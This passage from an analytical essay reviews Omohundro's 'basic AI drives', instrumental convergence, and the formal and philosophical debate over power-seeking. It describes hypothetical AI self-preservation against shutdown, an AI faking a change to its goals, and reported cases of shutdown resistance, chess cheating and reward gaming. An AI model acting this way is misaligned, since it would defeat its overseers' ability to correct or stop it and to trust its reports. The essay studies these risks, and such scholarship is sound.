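The last two assumptions are needed because any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function. A robot that lets its owner unplug it, for example, maximizes a function that assigns a high value to being unplugged. Calling a machine an expected utility maximizer therefore predicts nothing unless we also describe its utility function. Armstrong and his co-authors consider simple utility functions a reasonable but unproven assumption, because most proposed goals for AI are much simpler than human morality. A machine with many competing values would fit the assumptions less well than the chess robot does.

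They also offer a more charitable reading, in which Omohundro describes a simplified agent, much as supply and demand curves describe simplified buyers and sellers. Designers could then explain how their system differs from this agent and whether the difference makes it safer. This reading suits the chapter, where Omohundro expects the drives unless something counteracts them. It makes the argument a useful checklist for designers, but the argument can then no longer be used to establish how likely the drives are.

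### Goals that stop at the edge of the board

Jan Broersen objects that the chess example could not happen. In Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, he first argues that chess programs have no goals of their own, because the goals belong to the people who write them. He still accepts talk of a program's goals as a useful shorthand. His main point is that designers define a program's goal relative to a search space, the set of possibilities the program examines, which for a chess program is the game of chess. Winning has no meaning for the program outside that space, so he concludes that no amount of computing power will lead it to steal money or resist being unplugged.

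This is correct for an ordinary chess program, but Omohundro's example is a robot that can learn about the internet, money and its own plug. Broersen anticipates the reply that a program might search a wider space, and says that this reply begs the question. He accepts that such a program would find the strategies Omohundro describes. He writes that if someone teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

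Broersen concedes most of what Omohundro's argument needs. Omohundro is warning designers who give a machine wide abilities and a harmless-sounding goal, and who would be surprised by what it does. Broersen doubts that anyone could define or manage a fully general search space, but self-protection requires only one that includes the off switch and some way of guarding it. An assistant that can run code and use the web already has many options beyond its assigned task, though experiments are needed to find out whether it uses them to protect itself. Broersen's objection is most useful as a reason to limit what a machine can represent and do, which is also the idea behind the first stage of Safe-AI Scaffolding.

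### Can an agent's goal survive?

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, examined the drives together with Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. Häggström considered four lines of criticism of the combined theory and found them "far from conclusive", but serious enough to call for caution about its predictions.

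One objection is that the argument may not hold for goals that refer to the agent itself. A superintelligent machine whose final goal was to be stupid would have a reason to get rid of its intelligence. Omohundro excludes "perverse" systems, which covers many such cases. This is sensible for an engineer, but it means that "almost any goal" refers to the goals people are likely to give machines, not to every possible goal.

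The physicist Max Tegmark raises a second objection, that a goal may depend on a concept that turns out not to match the world. A machine whose goal is to maximize the number of souls that reach heaven might conclude that there is no heaven, and guarding its utility function would not help it decide what to do next. Omohundro's main formula avoids part of this problem because it assigns utility to sequences of sensations, which mean the same to the agent whatever physics it believes in. But such an agent gains by manipulating its own sensors. The chapter also allows a shaper to assign utility to states of the environment, and Tegmark's objection applies to agents shaped that way.

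If moral realism is right and some moral claims are objectively true, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover those truths and act on them. But it could discover a moral truth without caring about it, and an agent that judges every change by its present goal may see no reason to adopt a better one. In a related objection, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon claimed in 2021 that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They suggested that a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals as well as pursue them. Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument survives.

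A fourth objection is that human motivation doesn't divide neatly into means and ends. Häggström also discussed problems with this distinction in a 2019 interview, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Haggstrom on AI motivations and risk*. Someone may begin saving money for a purpose and end up valuing the money itself. If machines changed in the same way, they could keep gathering resources after losing the goal the resources once served, which would make them harder to predict but no safer.

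The most detailed challenge to goal preservation builds on an exception Omohundro allows, that an agent might adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that a machine may have many similar reasons to change its goals. They imagine an AI that values only paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. The programmers could not rely on a promise to respect their wishes, because the AI would have reason to break it once the danger had passed. The AI therefore changes its utility function to give their wishes equal weight.

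Suppose, to invent some figures, that the AI will make 1,000 paperclips if it stays on but has a 90% chance of being switched off. Its expected output is 100. If changing its goal persuades the programmers to leave it on, and it then spends half its effort on their wishes, it makes 500. The change therefore serves even the original goal. Changing only its behavior would work less well, because the programmers are responding to what the AI values.

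Such a change usually makes sense only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its utility function. Bargaining can give an agent similar reasons to change its utility function, according to Miller and colleagues. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will both get nothing. A paperclip maker that expects enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, so that enemies trying to hurt it would make more paperclips.

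A series of these bargains can go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance by agreeing to value both products equally. A powerful third machine, which values thumbtacks and wants no paperclips to exist, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, under the values they now share, the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maker ends up opposed to paperclips. It could have protected itself by accepting only changes that its original goal would also approve, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

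This doesn't refute Omohundro's reason for goal preservation, since the agent still judges each change by its current goal, but it shows that an agent can apply that test faithfully and still change its goal. People might use this to bargain for better values in a machine that depends on them. The opportunity disappears if the machine becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Until then, the machine would serve its original goal better by faking the change, if it could do so convincingly. Miller and colleagues say their analysis doesn't weaken the arguments about risk. Under intense competition, they expect the surviving machines to give up almost everything they originally valued in favor of whatever helps them influence others and stay alive. In that case, the drives for survival and resources would remain.

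## How was the argument restated and tested as instrumental convergence?

The name "instrumental convergence" comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a journal article that appeared while Omohundro's chapter was still forthcoming. Bostrom's thesis has two parts. Reaching certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those instrumental goals. He lists five kinds:

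- self-preservation
- "goal-content integrity", or keeping one's final goals unchanged
- cognitive enhancement, which includes gathering information
- better technology
- resource acquisition

In a footnote, Bostrom credits Omohundro with "two pioneering papers" and says the underlying idea is the same. He objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might sometimes resist. Filing a tax return keeps people with many different goals out of trouble, but no one would normally say they have a drive to do it. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), also rejects the term "instrumental goals", preferring "unintended instrumental actions", because a utility-maximizing agent has no drives or goals beyond its utility function.

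The two pioneering papers are "The Basic AI Drives" and the earlier paper on self-improving systems. Bostrom mentions the chapter only at the end of the footnote, as further reading, and lists it in his references under its working title, "Rationally-Shaped Artificial Intelligence".

### What Bostrom changed

Bostrom relies less than Omohundro on the idea that machines will make themselves fully rational. An agent can avoid Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss, by refusing to bet. Intelligence also may not be worth the resources it uses. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

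He also ranks goal preservation above survival for software agents. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine has little reason to protect any particular body, but it still needs its successors to share its goals. His exceptions to goal preservation include the chapter's case of goals that take too many resources to store. He adds agents that change their goals to win others' trust, and agents with a final goal about their own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

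Bostrom's other change is to argue that an agent may seek extra resources even when its goal is modest and seems to give it little use for them. He imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep acquiring resources to check its work again.

This depends on checking using up nothing the agent cares about. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent is 99% sure of it, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt by finding and correcting mistakes. The first check is worth 0.009 and the second 0.0009. If each check uses time or resources worth 0.001, the agent stops after one. Bostrom expects that an agent with mature technology and no rivals could gain resources with very little effort, because a single self-copying space probe could begin colonizing other star systems. He accepts that expansion may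 not be worthwhile for an agent with less technology or strong competitors.

### Taking resources from places the agent ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of resource gathering in a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region and decides how to share out its resources. Some actions produce new resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. The agent is "indifferent" to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

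Their central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually repay the energy that went into them. The model leads to three results:

- Taking a cheap lunch from a region the agent is indifferent to never lowers its utility, provided the plan uses only resources that the agent doesn't need elsewhere.
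- If the extra resources would raise the agent's utility in other regions, every best plan extracts something from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, but its best and worst states differ in value by at most c, the second result still holds when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

For example, if the state of the region where people live can change the agent's utility by at most 10, and using the region's resources elsewhere would add 12, then leaving the region alone cannot be the best plan.

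Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious, but their model makes the assumptions explicit. A critic who expects a powerful machine to leave people alone has to say whether the machine values their region enough to do so, or whether the resources there are too hard to extract. The model covers only part of the chapter's argument, because its agent acts on the regions from outside them and so has no off switch to guard.

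In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that the first two results are unsurprising, since they concern agents that care nothing about the region. He compares this to grinding up coffee beans every morning because he cares little about them. The third result depends on how much the agent values the region, and the agent's designers could set that value high. The agent might then move resources towards people instead of away from them. Thorstad also suggests having the agent estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally non-catastrophic, and ignore actions for which that likelihood is too low.

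That condition is broader than the penalties that fail in Omohundro's example of the robot at the cash machine, because the designer doesn't have to list every bad action. But it requires the agent to make honest and accurate estimates in situations unlike any it has met. The theorems give no reason to think this is impossible, but they don't show how to achieve it.

### Counting the goals that favor staying on

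Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose final version appeared in 2021, proved results that do cover shutdown. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get reward from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

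- $R$ is a reward function, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the possible ones.
- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect in total if it starts in state $s$.
- $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ already, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

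Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The same reasoning applies to an off switch. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If the rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best with probability 3/4.

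Turner and colleagues' argument doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the 10 falls on shutdown in only 6 of them. When they say that "most" reward functions favor an action, they mean that the action is best under most of these rearrangements. They apply the idea to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and surviving keeps thousands of possibilities open. For an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring.

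Turner and colleagues' results come closer to proving Omohundro's claim about shutdown than anything in the chapter or his 2011 slides, but they apply only to agents that act optimally in finite environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the restriction to optimal behavior and covered many ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

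### From counting goals to predicting behavior

In a second paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these counts predict very little, because an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines someone who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Helping comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings, as shutdown does in the example above, but no one would conclude that a decent person has a 75% chance of committing a crime. Upbringing makes some rankings much more likely than others, and Thorstad expects training to do the same for an intelligent machine.

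His "Dreamland" example shows that the count also depends on how the modeler describes shutdown. Suppose the single "off" state is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If there are nine outcomes in Dreamland and three outside it, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland three times out of four. By this count, designers could make the agent safe by giving it Dreamland as an option. If that seems absurd because the agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states doesn't reliably predict what the agent would do.

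Thorstad is right that the number of states alone can't settle the matter. But a machine with a job will usually prefer some of the outcomes in which it stays on to others, because its job is to bring those about. It may have no preference among different ways of being off. This difference is a reason to expect some resistance to shutdown, but it comes from the machine's task rather than the number of states.

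Thorstad's broader complaint is that an agent may find a goal useful without pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To support the fear that machines will disempower humanity, the argument has to show that many agents would pursue power so strongly that they would accept that result. The theorems about shutdown don't show this, because even an agent that wants to help people has a reason to avoid being shut down.

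### If the desires were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow grants much of what Thorstad disputes. He supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, then asks what the agent would probably do. He also separates two parts of Bostrom's thesis: that certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of ends, and that agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. Being a billionaire, for example, would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would probably fail and would take time he would rather spend on other things.

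Gallow finds that when an agent chooses once between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favor either, however the actions differ. With three or more actions, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An action with one certain outcome may suit the agent's desires extremely well or extremely badly. When an action could lead to many different outcomes, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so it is less often the best available. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three actions have chances of being chosen of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

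Gallow also finds tendencies towards preserving present desires and towards actions that allow more choices later, but no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. For instance, keeping a highly disruptive agent alive might leave more to chance than ending its life.

This is consistent with the three-in-four result because the two describe different choices. Suppose that staying on led to one of the three outcomes at random, and that every reward was as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it. The agent would then be equally likely to prefer staying on or shutting down. Staying on has an advantage because the agent can pick the best of the three later. Gallow accepts that later choices matter, but in an online discussion of his draft he pointed out that they also make an agent's plans less predictable, which counts against them. He didn't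 know which tendency would be stronger in the case under discussion.

His result on preserving desires, the one item on Bostrom's list that he confirms, is also disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Christian Tarsney partly defends the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including results that are only probable. If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival is usually such an option, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing, with roughly the same results as if it had been destroyed.

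But most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can predict all of them. Which option gives an agent more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, because its chance of success is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

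The exception is an agent that could gain almost total control, since this would help with nearly any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict much more about a machine with a good chance of such control than about one living among many strong rivals. Shulman reached a similar conclusion by comparing attacking with cooperating. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent machine would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that real machines will have random goals, so the figure can't be used to estimate how likely they are to seek power.

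*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to Gallow by deriving the direction of an incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It acknowledges that knowing the direction but not the size gives "an incentive, not a prediction", which fairly describes what the formal work has established so far. An agent often has some reason to keep running and keep its options open, but the strength of that reason depends on its goals, its alternatives and its chances of success.

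Later authors mostly take the argument from Omohundro's early papers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Turner and colleagues, and Tarsney cite "The Basic AI Drives" for the claims they examine. Gallow cites two of the early papers, and "The Basic AI Drives" is the only Omohundro paper in Thorstad's reference lists. The proofs described here don't use the chapter's own model of shaped machines.

### What trained systems do

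Experiments can test which goals and habits training produces, a question the proofs leave open. Several of the examples Thorstad collects involve simple systems that learned something their designers didn't intend. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. This resembles the wireheading Omohundro described, but it doesn't require a plan, because an agent that tries many actions and repeats the ones that raise its reward could arrive at the bucket by accident.

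Another agent learned to open chests with keys. When its designers put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Keys were useful to it only for opening chests, so an agent reasoning about means and ends would have stopped collecting and started opening. Training had made collecting keys a habit or a goal of its own, which looks from the outside like a drive to acquire resources. A third agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, cut them down so fast in new surroundings that it destroyed the forest. An agent planning for its future supply would have left some standing.

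These cases support the worry that machines will pursue goals nobody chose, but they weaken the inference from resource-gathering to instrumental reasoning. Thorstad notes that many such examples come from very simple systems, and he expects language models to make fewer mistakes of this kind. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked if it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research, a scenario he took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

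The answer shows that the model could recognize the moral problem when someone pointed it out. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do while working towards a goal on its own. The model could have given the same answer by imitating the many human texts that condemn such experiments, or because it was trained to refuse harmful requests.

Tests of what models do are more relevant to Omohundro's argument than tests of what they say. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested language models for resistance to shutdown and for cheating at chess. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explained the resistance to shutdown. A model that is told to finish a task, and also learns that someone is about to switch it off, may misjudge whether its user cares more about the task or the shutdown.

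Changing the instructions is a good way to test this explanation. If the model stops resisting once the user says clearly that shutdown takes priority, self-protection was probably not its overriding goal. That result would still be compatible with Omohundro's claim, because a clear order to allow shutdown might counteract the drive for self-protection.

Other changes could separate the remaining explanations. A model that resists shutdown for instrumental reasons should resist more when it has a lot of work left, and should stop resisting when shutdown no longer affects its task. If it is imitating stories about rebellious machines, its behavior should depend on how closely the situation resembles those stories. A habit from training, such as getting past anything that interrupts a task, should appear with harmless obstacles as well as off switches.

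A model that cheats at chess resembles Omohundro's robot, but its cheating tests a different part of his argument. It shows that the model will break rules to win, but not that the model would protect itself or gather resources it didn't need for the game.
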